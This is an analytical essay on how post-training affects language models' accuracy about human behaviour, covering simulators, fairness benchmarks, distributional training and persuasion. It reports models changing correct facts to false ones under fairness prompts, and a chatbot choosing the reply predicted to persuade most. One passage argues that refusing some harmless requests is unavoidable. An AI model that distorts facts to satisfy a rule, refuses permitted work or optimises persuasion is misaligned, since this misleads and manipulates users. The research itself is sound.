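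A second experiment went in the other direction, from choices to preferences. The models saw 47 decisions between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. In the original psychology experiment, people had ranked the same decisions almost exactly as they would if they assumed that others choose rationally (a correlation of 0.98). GPT-4o's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.97, and at 0.87 when the items were electric shocks, which people want to avoid.

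GPT-4o expects people to act more sensibly than they do, and people make a similar mistake about one another. Liu and colleagues propose treating alignment with human expectations and alignment with human behaviour as separate goals, perhaps with a separate model for each. They suspect that imitation training favours alignment with behaviour, while RLHF favours alignment with expectations. If so, raters would be poor judges of whether a simulated person is realistic, since a choice can look human to them because it is more sensible than what most people do.

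The experiment included no base models, so it doesn't show that post-training caused the error. Liu and colleagues suggest the error may also come from training on books and articles whose editors had removed lapses of logic. They didn't ask people to predict choices in the same gambles, so we don't know whether the models predict worse than people do. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may differ. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several model families the economics and psychology experiments that first documented human biases. On tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more humanlike answers, while on tasks about beliefs they often gave rational ones. But these were the models' own answers, not predictions of what people would do.

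### Facts and values about social groups

Fairness training can produce a similar confusion. Many tests of bias change the group in a question and check that the answer stays the same, which is right for a loan application and wrong for a question about which group a law protects. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. (Angelina Wang, who led this study, is not the Wang of the calibration work.)

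Wang and colleagues separate descriptive questions, which ask what the world is like, from normative ones, which depend on values. They built four benchmarks of each kind, each with 2,000 questions. One descriptive benchmark asks which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Another asks about American law, for example whether a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. Laws are norms, but what a law permits is a fact, which a model can report without endorsing the law. The normative benchmarks ask, for instance, which of two assumptions about a person would be more harmful. The researchers acknowledge that readers may dispute the values behind the normative questions.

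The groups differ in a relevant way in only half the questions. The difference awareness score is the share of those questions that the model gets right. The contextual awareness score falls when the model picks a group in the other half, where it shouldn't. A model that correctly picks a group on 600 of the 1,000 questions with a real difference, and wrongly picks one on 150 of the 1,000 without, scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 600/(600 + 150) = 0.8 for contextual awareness. A model that always answers "neither group" would get zero for difference awareness but a perfect score on a test that only rewards equal treatment.

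Of the ten post-trained models tested in late 2024, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o were the fairest by existing benchmarks, with scores of 0.95 or more, but they rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. When the researchers prompted three larger models with standard instructions to avoid bias, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The drop was larger on questions of value, but some models also changed correct factual answers to incorrect ones. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was.

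That reversal is the clearest example of a rule for conduct changing a claim about the world. The instruction was about fairness, and the number of women in the occupation hadn't changed. Wang and colleagues also tried prompts that encouraged attention to differences, which raised difference awareness but led models to report differences where there were none. Like Liu and colleagues, they didn't compare the models with base models, so they can only suspect that post-training caused the weakness.

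### Lies, occupations and revenge

In the used-car example, an assistant that sells a car for its owner should disclose the fault. If it always does, its conduct differs from the sellers' by 0.6 in total variation distance, and all of that difference is an improvement. But if a buyer asks how often private sellers hide faults, the right answer is about 60%. An assistant that says 10%, because it has learned that honest people disclose faults, leaves the buyer unprotected. Scored on individual sellers, a forecast of 10% has a log loss of 1.42 nats, compared with 0.67 for a forecast of 60% and 0.69 for a forecast of 50%.

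The same low score can therefore reflect an improvement or an error, depending on the task in the prompt. If the prompt is "you are selling a car, what do you do?", there can be a good reason for an honest model to answer differently from a human. But its honesty doesn't justify a wrong answer when the task is to predict someone else's next decision from a record of their earlier ones. Prompts from psychology experiments are often ambiguous between these two tasks, because the instructions address the participant as "you". In the multi-round games, however, base models were still more accurate than post-trained ones when they were explicitly prompted to predict what a participant had decided.

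If 85% of a country's nurses are women, a model should say so, and a hospital that wants to recruit more men needs to know it. The figure shouldn't affect the model's conduct when it sorts applications, either in a woman's favour or against a man, because it doesn't show how well either would do the job. Whether the hospital ought to recruit more men is a question of values. A model can set out the arguments, but it can't do so sensibly if it denies the imbalance.

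Bargaining is harder because good advice depends on both. Suppose a user is dividing $100 with a former business partner who bears a grudge. The user makes one offer, and if the partner rejects it, both get nothing. The next table compares the partner's true chance of accepting with the estimate from a model that predicts he will take any money he is offered.

| Offer to the partner | User keeps | True chance of acceptance | User's true expected gain | Model's estimated chance | Gain the model expects |
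|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $80 | 10% | $8 | 95% | $76 |
| $40 | $60 | 60% | $36 | 97% | $58 |
| $50 | $50 | 90% | $45 | 99% | $49.50 |

The model recommends offering $20, which earns the user $8 on average, whereas an even split would earn $45. A model that predicted the partner would be forgiving would make the same mistake. To avoid it, either model would need to predict that the partner will be vindictive, but would not need to be vindictive itself.

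If the user is the one with the grudge, the assistant's conduct matters more. The good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe might try to calm the user. Yet Leibo and colleagues point out that retaliation serves a purpose when people deal with each other repeatedly. In tit for tat, whether Bob may appropriately defect depends on whether Alice defected in the last round, and anger at being shortchanged helps deter people from doing it again. An assistant that treated every wish to retaliate as poor judgement would misunderstand these relationships and sometimes give bad advice. It can discourage cruelty and still acknowledge that a credible threat to walk away may work.

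### When assistants play the user

Developers increasingly test chatbots on simulated users, because real ones are slow and expensive. They usually tell another chatbot to play the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that post-training makes chatbots bad at this role, because it teaches them to be thorough, clear and cooperative. Real users type as little as they can, reveal what they want bit by bit, and leave without saying goodbye.

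They instead trained a model to play the user. Starting from base versions of Llama 3, they used about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to train the model to write the person's messages, given a short summary of what the person wanted. The resulting UserLM-8b scored 64 out of 100 at recognising the end of a conversation, compared with 1 for GPT-4o. When the assistant in the conversation said it didn't know an answer and asked for help, GPT-4o dropped the role of user and tried to answer in about 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

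As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on programming and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. A developer who relied on the first figure could release a product that real people find much harder to use than expected. But no real people attempted these tasks, so the lower figure isn't necessarily right. UserLM-8b also invented extra demands, such as a particular function name, which may have made some tasks harder than a real user would.

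The same study offers some evidence on whether post-training destroys knowledge of people or only hides it. Before further training, the chat versions of Llama predicted users' messages better than the base versions did, so base models don't always have the advantage. But after both were trained on the same conversations, using a million examples, the models that started from base versions did better on a separate collection of conversations. This evidence comes from only two small models from one developer, but it suggests that some of what post-training removes is hard to restore.

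In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks. On an index combining behaviour, task success and ratings, different groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 for similarity to one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 for similarity to people. Simulated customers volunteered all their details at once, rarely got annoyed, and quietly changed course when the assistant made a mistake, so the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated the assistant too generously.

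UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on this index, below GPT-4o's 71.2. Its reactions to errors were closer to people's than GPT-4o's were (80 against 72), but the way it gave out information was much less humanlike (51 against 84). A model trained on casual chats may not supply the booking number that a customer changing a flight would have ready. Training a model to imitate users therefore helps, but mainly with the kind of users it was trained on.

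Simulated users also misrepresent some people more than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar shopping tasks. The simulators worked least well as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a company that tests only on simulated customers could miss the failures that most affect these speakers.

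Survey research has the same problem. *Answering the persona, not the person*, a 2026 paper on synthetic respondents, describes 19 preregistered studies in which researchers built "digital twins" of particular people from detailed data about them. The twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only about 0.2. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports that the twins' answers also varied too little in 154 of 164 outcomes. It also cites a finding that 68–83% of effects absent in people were statistically significant in synthetic data.

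Low variance alone could produce many such false findings. Suppose two groups of 100 people differ by 2 points on a scale where individual answers have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2/100), or about 2.8, so a gap of 2 could easily be chance. If simulated people differ by only a quarter as much, the standard error falls to 0.7 and the same gap looks like strong evidence. Correct averages don't prevent this. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, compared models with an unpublished 2010 experiment on purchases of instant noodles in Korea. Some models that matched the average well were further from the real spread of quantities than a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions.

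### Fiction, role-play and advice

Someone could object that conduct and claims can't be separated so neatly. A novelist who asks for a dishonest car dealer wants the model to write lies. The model behaves well by portraying the dealer's dishonesty accurately, since it isn't trying to make the novelist believe the lies, and a dealer who volunteered every fault would be badly written. Leibo and colleagues make a similar allowance for a medieval character who declares that men should protect women, in a community that has chosen that kind of fantasy.

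Fiction can still contain claims about the world. Wang and colleagues open with the Google image generator that drew racially diverse Nazis. A picture of an imaginary army can look however the user likes, but a request for a historical one is partly a request for facts about the past, and the generator got those facts wrong by following a rule about representation. Often the request doesn't make clear whether the user wants something invented or something accurate. If someone asks for a story about a nurse, the model doesn't have to make the nurse a woman because of the 85% figure, or a man for the sake of fairness. Wang and colleagues suggest letting the user choose, as Google's translation service does when it renders the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

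Role-play for research needs a firmer rule. When a developer's limits rule out an answer, the model should refuse openly and never falsify the portrayal. For example, a sociologist piloting a questionnaire on prejudice may ask a model to answer as a prejudiced respondent. If the model declines to write answers the developer considers too harmful, the sociologist will notice and can work around the gap. If it instead plays a respondent who is more tolerant than the real ones, she gets false data without warning.

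Advice is the hardest of the three because a recommendation mixes a forecast with a judgement of what is worth doing. In the bargaining table, the chances of acceptance are claims about the partner, which his behaviour can prove wrong. The decisions to maximise the user's gain and not to deceive the partner are matters of conduct. A user who doubts the advice can ask for the forecast alone. Even the word "vindictive" both describes the partner and condemns him, but the assistant can say instead that he has turned down money three times to make a point.

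Choosing what to mention is still a decision about conduct. Telling a nervous seller that 60% of people hide faults may encourage him to do the same, so an assistant could reasonably leave the figure out if he only asked for help with the advertisement. People will disagree about that choice, but if he asks for the figure, the correct answer is still 60%.

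## Can one model behave well and still describe people accurately?

In principle, a single model can disclose every fault in the used car it is selling and still report that 60% of private sellers hide faults. The practical problem is training a model to describe people accurately without making it a worse assistant. Most attempts change the training data or the reward, while a few leave the assistant unchanged and get predictions about people from a second model.

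### Training on what people did

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that researchers trained further on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. The objective was again log loss, but only on the participants' responses. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments in Psych-201 that were new to it, and it predicted people better than its base model by an average d of 0.28. That gain is more than twice the average drop in accuracy from instruction tuning (0.11). Its standard error is 0.10, so the true gain could plausibly be from 0.08 to 0.48.

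On the *SIMBENCH* questions, Hu and colleagues found that Centaur scored 8.54 and the ordinary post-trained version of the same model scored 16.56, both better than the base model. General instruction tuning did best on questions where people agree, while Centaur kept the base model's ability to predict answers to questions that divide people.

Binz and colleagues conclude that post-training can help. Centaur shows that further training doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people, and that the effect depends on what the training rewards. But nobody trained Centaur to be an assistant, and neither study measured how well it answers factual questions or refuses harmful requests, so it doesn't show that one model can both predict people and behave well. Its last place at stating distributions in *BehaviorBench* suggests that it would make a poor assistant.

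### Training on many distributions

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses a much wider range of data and has three aims. The first is steerability, defined broadly as the ability to adjust to any new information in the prompt, including examples of a person's earlier answers. The second is coverage, meaning the model can produce all the valid answers to a prompt, not just one of them. The third is distribution matching, which also requires the right frequencies. A model that gives all three valid answers equally often has full coverage but matches the hypothetical city's 50/30/20 split poorly.

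The training data come from more than 40 sources and cover more than 90 tasks, such as producing one person's survey answers, poems of a given form, or random draws from a bell curve. Each training text starts with a description of the task, followed by outputs in random order, and the log loss counts only the outputs. For the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits, in the right proportions. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones. If someone's first three survey answers are conservative, the model should shift its prediction for the fourth, but only as far as three answers justify. The researchers leave the description out of one text in five, so the model has to infer the task from the outputs alone.

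They trained the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B in this way and tested them on tasks from other sources. The table shows averages over the three families. The last column comes from a side experiment that applied Spectrum Tuning to the ordinary post-trained models instead.

| | Base | Ordinary post-trained | Spectrum, from base | Spectrum, from post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
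| Divergence from target distributions | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Log loss on multiple-choice tasks, relative to Spectrum | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Distinct valid answers in 100 attempts, from a description alone | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 |

The divergence is the squared Jensen–Shannon distance, and most of the targets are human answers. In 21 comparisons with base models, Spectrum Tuning matched the target better in ten, about as well in ten and worse in one. Base models give few valid answers from a description because they often fail to do the task. Ordinary post-trained models also give few, because they repeat themselves.

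The last column also bears on whether post-training destroys knowledge of people. After the same training, models that started as assistants matched the distributions as closely as those that started as base models, though their log loss stayed 8% higher on multiple-choice tasks. The test tasks came from different sources than the training tasks, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers. Most of what the assistants seemed to have lost was recoverable. This is more encouraging than the result for simulated chatbot users, where starting from a base model gave a clear advantage.

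Spectrum Tuning doesn't produce a finished assistant, however. On tests of general ability, its models did about as well as base models and generally worse than ordinary post-trained ones. On open-ended chat prompts, the Gemma version often failed to meet specific requirements, such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest combining the strengths of both kinds of model, but they also say that giving the single best chat answer and covering a distribution may conflict so much that developers will need separate models.

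Training on questions with a single correct answer can make a model too narrow, even under log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. When the researchers kept the format and the loss but used such questions, the divergence was 0.111, compared with 0.086 for the same amount of Spectrum data and 0.083 for the base models.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, an October 2026 study, looks at how far such training carries over. The study trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small post-trained model, on about 1,500 Pew questions, using log loss on the share of people who chose each option. On questions left out of training, the average Wasserstein distance from the public's answers fell from about 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the temperature lowered it only to 0.17, so training did more than make the model less confident. In another experiment with eight topics, training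 on one topic improved the match on almost all the others. The gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions.

The side effects were hard to predict. Training on opinions lowered the model's scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, perhaps because both tasks use lettered options. Training on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers to questions such as what people read besides books, raised its MMLU scores but damaged its writing. The model stopped partway through about one story in three and wrote jokes without punchlines, although the set-ups were more varied than before. The damage might be smaller in a larger model, but a developer would have to test for it each time.

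### Rewarding the right proportions

Developers who want to keep reinforcement learning can instead change what it rewards. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer Pew questions as particular respondents. Rewarding a model for matching each respondent's answer pushes it towards the most common answer, as with Model B. So they added another reward, equal to the share of a demographic group that gave an answer minus how often the model has recently given that answer for the group. If 60% of the group say yes and the model says yes 99% of the time, another yes earns 0.60 − 0.99 = −0.39 and a no earns 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39.

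The two rewards still pull in different directions. Suppose that nothing in the prompt reveals who will say yes, and that the model says yes with frequency p. With equal weights, as in the study, the average total rewards are

yes: (0.60 − p) + 0.60

no: (0.40 − (1 − p)) + 0.40

These are equal when p is 0.70. Training would settle near 70% yes, between the group's 60% and the 100% that the accuracy reward alone would produce.

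In the experiment, the added reward lowered the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.104 to 0.068 for new respondents and from 0.103 to 0.088 for new questions. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. Ma and colleagues used one dataset and one small model, and they didn't test how the training affected the model's behavior as an assistant.

They also found that a low divergence can be misleading. A version trained directly on the distributions reached 0.0075, far lower than either reward achieved, but it barely distinguished one group from another. The differences between its simulated groups and the public correlated with the real differences at only 0.08, compared with 0.22 before training and 0.33 with the combined reward. A baseline that gave every respondent the American public's overall distribution had the lowest divergence, 0.0071, so a developer who looked only at divergence would choose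 a model that ignores differences between groups.

### Limiting how far a view can fall

Dierking and colleagues keep the usual reward and add a limit on how rarely, or how often, a perspective can appear. The developer sets a target q(s), the share of answers that should express perspective s. If P(s) is the share that actually does, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀) − γ KL(P‖q)

Here β is again the weight of the penalty for diverging from the starting model, and γ is the weight of the new penalty. (Dierking and colleagues write both weights as inverses.) The new penalty applies only to prompts on which the developer wants several perspectives.

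Their main theorem is that the optimal model differs from the ordinary one only in how often each perspective appears. Let π* be the result of ordinary tuning and P*(s) the share of its answers that express perspective s. If the developer insists on matching the target exactly, the new probability of an answer is

π(y) = π*(y) × q(s) / P*(s)

where s is the perspective that answer y expresses. All answers with the same perspective are multiplied by the same factor, so their odds relative to one another stay the same.

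For example, suppose that ordinary tuning makes a model say yes 99% of the time, and that 90% of its yes answers and 90% of its no answers are polite, while the rest are curt. If the target is 60% yes and 40% no, the model gives a polite yes 54% of the time, a curt yes 6%, a polite no 36% and a curt no 4%. Yes and no answers are each still 90% polite, because the KL divergence from the ordinary optimum splits into one part for the mix of perspectives and another for the choice of answers within each perspective. The target restricts only the mix, so there is no benefit to changing the choice of answers within each perspective.

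With a finite γ the model ends up between the ordinary result and the target:

P(s) ∝ P*(s)^(1−a) q(s)^a, with a = γ/(β + γ)

In the 60/40 case, with a starting model that says yes 60% of the time, raters who prefer yes by 60 to 40, and β at 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Weight of the new penalty (γ) | Model says yes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 10 | 61% |

The limit also holds as β approaches zero, where ordinary tuning would cause complete preference collapse. With γ at 1, the share of yes answers would stop at about 69%. But a large enough difference in reward can still make a view very rare.

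Matching the target perfectly lowers the original objective by exactly β KL(q‖P*), which is about 0.11 here. That loss is a little over a quarter of the 0.405 difference in reward between a yes and a no.

The theorems assume that the model can represent any distribution and that each answer expresses one perspective. They don't cover stance-distribution matching, the looser method used in practice. In this method, one judge model identifies which prompts involve a given value, and another rates each answer on a seven-point scale between two opposing views. To avoid sampling many answers to every prompt, the method pools the ratings across prompts. A model that always says yes to six of ten questions and no to the other four would therefore satisfy a pooled 60/40 target, though it would never give both answers to any one question.

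Dierking and colleagues report only two training runs, both on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a target for another. The rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% of answers in one run and from 82% to 91% in the other. Divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 for views on authority and from 1.12 to 0.67 for individualism. The improvement for individualism came mostly from fewer neutral answers, which the target excluded. The researchers used the same judge model for training and evaluation, and they didn't check whether the models remained steerable or useful in other ways.

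The targets were also invented, with half the weight on each side of the scale. A developer could take them from a survey instead, but the method would then control only how often the model expresses each view. It would not train the model to predict other people's views more accurately.

### Several rewards instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of them. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the combined weight of the reward models that prefer one of them equals the share of raters who prefer it. For example, if 60% of raters prefer "yes" to "no", a reward model that prefers "yes" could have a weight of 0.6 and one that prefers "no" a weight of 0.4.

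The developer would then tune a separate language model on each reward and pick one at random for each conversation, with probability set by its weight. Even if each of the two models gave the answer its reward favours 99% of the time, users would still get a yes in 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 60%, of conversations. The amplification that causes preference collapse would still happen inside each model, but the minority answer would appear in about 40% of conversations. The developer could also show a user all the models' answers, or let users choose a model.

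Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can reduce the average squared error to ε with a number of reward models proportional to 1/ε, however many raters there are. They also prove that the developer can remove the reward models that match the raters least and lose only a limited amount of calibration, so the set doesn't have to include extreme views.

The researchers trained sets of up to eight reward models on four datasets with several ratings per comparison. In many cases, sets of two to four were better calibrated than the best possible single model that always scores the majority's choice higher. This baseline is weaker than it sounds, because it counts only which answer scores higher. An ordinary reward model also records the size of the gap, and under the Bradley–Terry model a gap of 0.405 already corresponds to a 60% preference for the higher-scoring answer. The information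 about the minority is usually lost later, when a language model is trained to maximise the reward. To show that their approach prevents this loss, the researchers would have to tune language models on the rewards. They instead used the reward models to rank ready-made answers, so the effect on assistant quality is unknown. Training and storing several models also takes more compute and storage.

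The reward models in a calibrated set also don't necessarily represent real groups of people. Suppose that raters split evenly on two questions. The same half may prefer yes on both, or those who prefer yes on one may prefer no on the other. The shares are identical in both cases, so fitting reward models to them can't establish which is true. The set could match every split and still include models that combine opinions few people hold together.

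Raters report which answers they prefer, which can differ from what people do. For example, raters might all favour an answer in which a car seller is honest, even if 60% of sellers hide faults. The model couldn't learn that 60% figure from the rewards, even if they were perfectly calibrated.

### Dividing the work between models

If one model can't do both jobs, a developer can use two. The best evidence on how to divide the work comes from Grief-Albert and colleagues, who tested models on 59 Pew questions about the economy. In the simulation task, each model answered in its own words as a member of the public or of one of six groups, and a judge model sorted the replies into the survey's options. In the other task, each model stated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers. An even split across the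 options would score 0.271.

| | Base, simulating | Post-trained, simulating | Base, stating | Post-trained, stating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

A good assistant is enough for somebody who wants to know how opinion divides. When Claude Opus 4.6 stated the percentages, its error was 0.142, lower than any result in the table. The base models barely beat an even split when they simulated people, though they did better on the Wasserstein distance, which gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option.

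Base models have a clearer advantage when the user needs the text itself. The differences between their simulated groups were about 70% as large as the real ones. Post-trained models made the differences roughly twice as large as the real ones, turning Democrats and Republicans into caricatures. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model asked to play a voter responds as an assistant character playing a voter, but they acknowledge that a loss of randomness alone might explain the results equally well.

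Someone preparing to negotiate with a resentful former business partner could use both kinds of model. A base model, or a specialist like Centaur, would play the partner, and the assistant would give advice. The assistant would need to recognise when its own forecasts are unreliable and pass those questions to the other model. That model would also need supervision, since it has had no safety training. Only the developers of the strongest models could build such a system with them, because they don't release the base versions.

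Another option is to blend a base model with its post-trained version by averaging their parameters, which requires no further training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) do this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. Their best blend scored 20.4 on *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark Hu also led the work on, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the post-trained one. Since they report the blend that did best on the test, some of the gain may be luck.

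The next table shows how blending affected Gemma 3 12B. MMLU-Pro is the academic test from the *SIMBENCH* comparison, the instruction test checks whether the model meets requirements such as word counts, and a higher safety score means less toxic text.

| Weight of the post-trained model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | Instructions followed | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19% | 43 |
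| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 48% | 43 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55% | 55 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76% | 58 |
| 1 (post-trained) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77% | 86 |

An even blend of the base and post-trained models is more accurate than either and has half the post-trained model's calibration error, but it follows far fewer instructions and loses all the safety gained in post-training. A blend with a weight of 0.9 on the post-trained model follows instructions almost as well as that model does, but still loses about two thirds of the safety gain. Hu and colleagues point out that a blend is no less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download, but this is little reassurance to a company that wants to offer the blend to the public as an assistant.

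### Which conflicts are real

Much of the conflict comes from current training objectives and data. Preference tuning rewards the best answer, and many training questions have only one answer. Training on varied human data makes models better at predicting people, so a second stage of training does not have to reduce descriptive accuracy. Some qualities of a good assistant also help with description. For example, large post-trained models state percentages more accurately than their base versions do.

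But none of these studies produced a model that is both a first-rate assistant and as good as a base model at simulating people. The obvious experiment is to mix data like Spectrum Tuning's into a full post-training recipe, then test how well the resulting model simulates people, follows instructions and stays safe. If a large model kept its quality on all three, that would suggest the smallest model got worse at stories and general knowledge because of its limited capacity.

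Better training can't remove the conflict over default answers. When a prompt allows only a yes or no, a model can't answer yes to it both 60% and 99% of the time, so the developer has to choose. The penalty in Dierking and colleagues' objective only makes that tradeoff explicit. The conflict disappears if the answer can be longer or the prompt can name the task.

Safety is harder to protect by changing the prompt. An accurate simulation of people includes swindlers and bigots, and a model that will play anyone on request can also write a convincing fraudulent email for a user who calls it research. A developer can limit the most realistic simulations to approved researchers, or accept that the public assistant will portray some people inaccurately. Either way, the model has to refuse some harmless requests because it can't always tell who is asking.

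## Should descriptive fidelity be a separate target?

Descriptive fidelity here means accuracy about what people do and think. A developer who knows how to train for it still has to decide whether an assistant needs it. Researchers lean towards three answers, though few defend any of them in full.

### Three answers

One answer is that descriptive fidelity is part of alignment. Wu and Bodhwani come closest to this view in calling human disagreement "part of the alignment target", but they are writing about preferences and opinions, so applying the claim to behaviour in general goes beyond what they say. The best argument for the broader claim is that nearly every request requires an assistant to guess what someone wants or how someone will react. A model that misjudges people will therefore fail its users generally, while one that is weak at chemistry will fail only a few. But swindlers also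 read people well, so accuracy about people can be at most one component of alignment. A kind but naive model also seems more ill-informed than misaligned.

Another answer treats fidelity as a capability, to be measured separately from alignment. Binz and colleagues distinguish similarity to human behaviour from alignment in the safety sense. They call the drop in fidelity they found a form of "alignment tax", the usual name for the loss of pretrained abilities in post-training. On this view, a model can become better aligned and worse at predicting people, just as it might become safer and worse at translation. Binz and colleagues still want developers to preserve the ability, because accurate simulations could help to train psychiatrists, plan lessons and test policies.

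The last answer is to leave fidelity to dedicated simulators. Shapira and colleagues distinguish a model "of" human behaviour from a model "for" human use, and recommend base models for predicting interactions over many rounds. But they also hope for training methods that add helpfulness while preserving the distribution of behaviour. The stronger claim, that an assistant needn't describe people accurately at all, is again a reconstruction. The argument for it is that specialised models can do that work instead. MobLab's *Be.FM* describes an open model built to represent human behaviour, and Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* describes agents based on two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. These agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did when they retook the survey two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their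 own answers, the agents would match 68%.

A specialised model for predicting behaviour works for a researcher who needs a thousand simulated respondents. It works less well in ordinary conversation, where users ask their assistant whether a landlord will accept late rent or how a colleague will take criticism. Answering such questions requires the assistant to forecast human behaviour, even if the developer has built a separate model for that.

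### What nobody measures

The most detailed proposal for a separate target concerns factual calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026), Mario Sanz-Guerrero and Katharina von der Wense argue that training optimises what developers measure, and developers generally don't measure calibration. They looked at technical reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration, although OpenAI had done so for GPT-4 in 2023. The researchers offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Developers may also run calibration tests without publishing the results.

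Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score and every major leaderboard to have a column for it. They also want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in method, like leaving out basic training settings. The score is easy to add because it requires only the model's confidence in each answer and a judgement of whether the answer was right. Most benchmarks already provide the judgement, and a model can output its confidence. Long free-form answers need more research first, since it is often unclear what would make a whole essay correct.

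The choice of score matters. They discuss three: expected calibration error, the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better) and AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so at 0.5, confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the next table, three imagined models each get 90% of the easier half of the questions right and 50% of the harder half.

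| Confidence on easier and harder questions | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 50% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 99% and 80% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

The calibration error gives the first model a perfect score, although its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. AUROC doesn't measure the third model's overconfidence. The Brier score is best for the second model but doesn't show what is wrong with the others. A leaderboard with a single calibration column could therefore encourage developers to build models like the first.

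The same method would extend to predictions of individuals, which would be checked against what the person did instead of an answer key. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense don't propose this, but their argument applies at least as well here. The gap that Binz and colleagues found between base and post-trained Qwen models widened over four generations. One would expect this if nobody was checking for the gap, but it is weak evidence about the cause because the developers changed much else over the same period.

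### Two goals and one reward

Shapira and colleagues give a second reason for a separate target. They argue that training on a single reward model of raters' preferences can't also preserve the full distribution of human behaviour. On the 60/40 question, no fixed rewards for "yes" and "no" make answering yes 60% of the time score higher than every other split. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can keep the share at 60%, but only with the right starting model and penalty weight.

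The argument doesn't apply to stated estimates. A developer can train these with the squared-error reward used for stated confidence, scoring each estimate against a randomly drawn person's answer instead of an answer key. If 60% of people say yes, the model then scores best on average by stating 60%. A single reward function could also favour honesty when the task is to sell a car and accuracy when the task is to describe how sellers behave. Ordinary preference tuning lacks the data for this. A rater who reads "about 60%" can't tell whether it is right without a survey, and may prefer a more flattering figure.

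Combining conduct and fidelity in one overall score also hides which of the two a model lacks. Suppose an evaluator marks each out of 100 and averages them. A well-behaved model that misjudges people might score 95 for conduct and 45 for fidelity, while an accurate but dishonest model scores 45 and 95. Both average 70, but the first needs better fidelity and the second needs better conduct, and only the second is dangerous to release.

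### Does predicting people help a model to persuade them?

The most serious objection is that a model that understands people well can also exploit them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The worry is manipulation, but better prediction could help a model do either.

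*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence. Almost 77,000 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models and rated their opinion before and after. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. On two open Llama models, this increased the average change of opinion by 2.32 percentage points. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the leading commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points, possibly because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help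 much.

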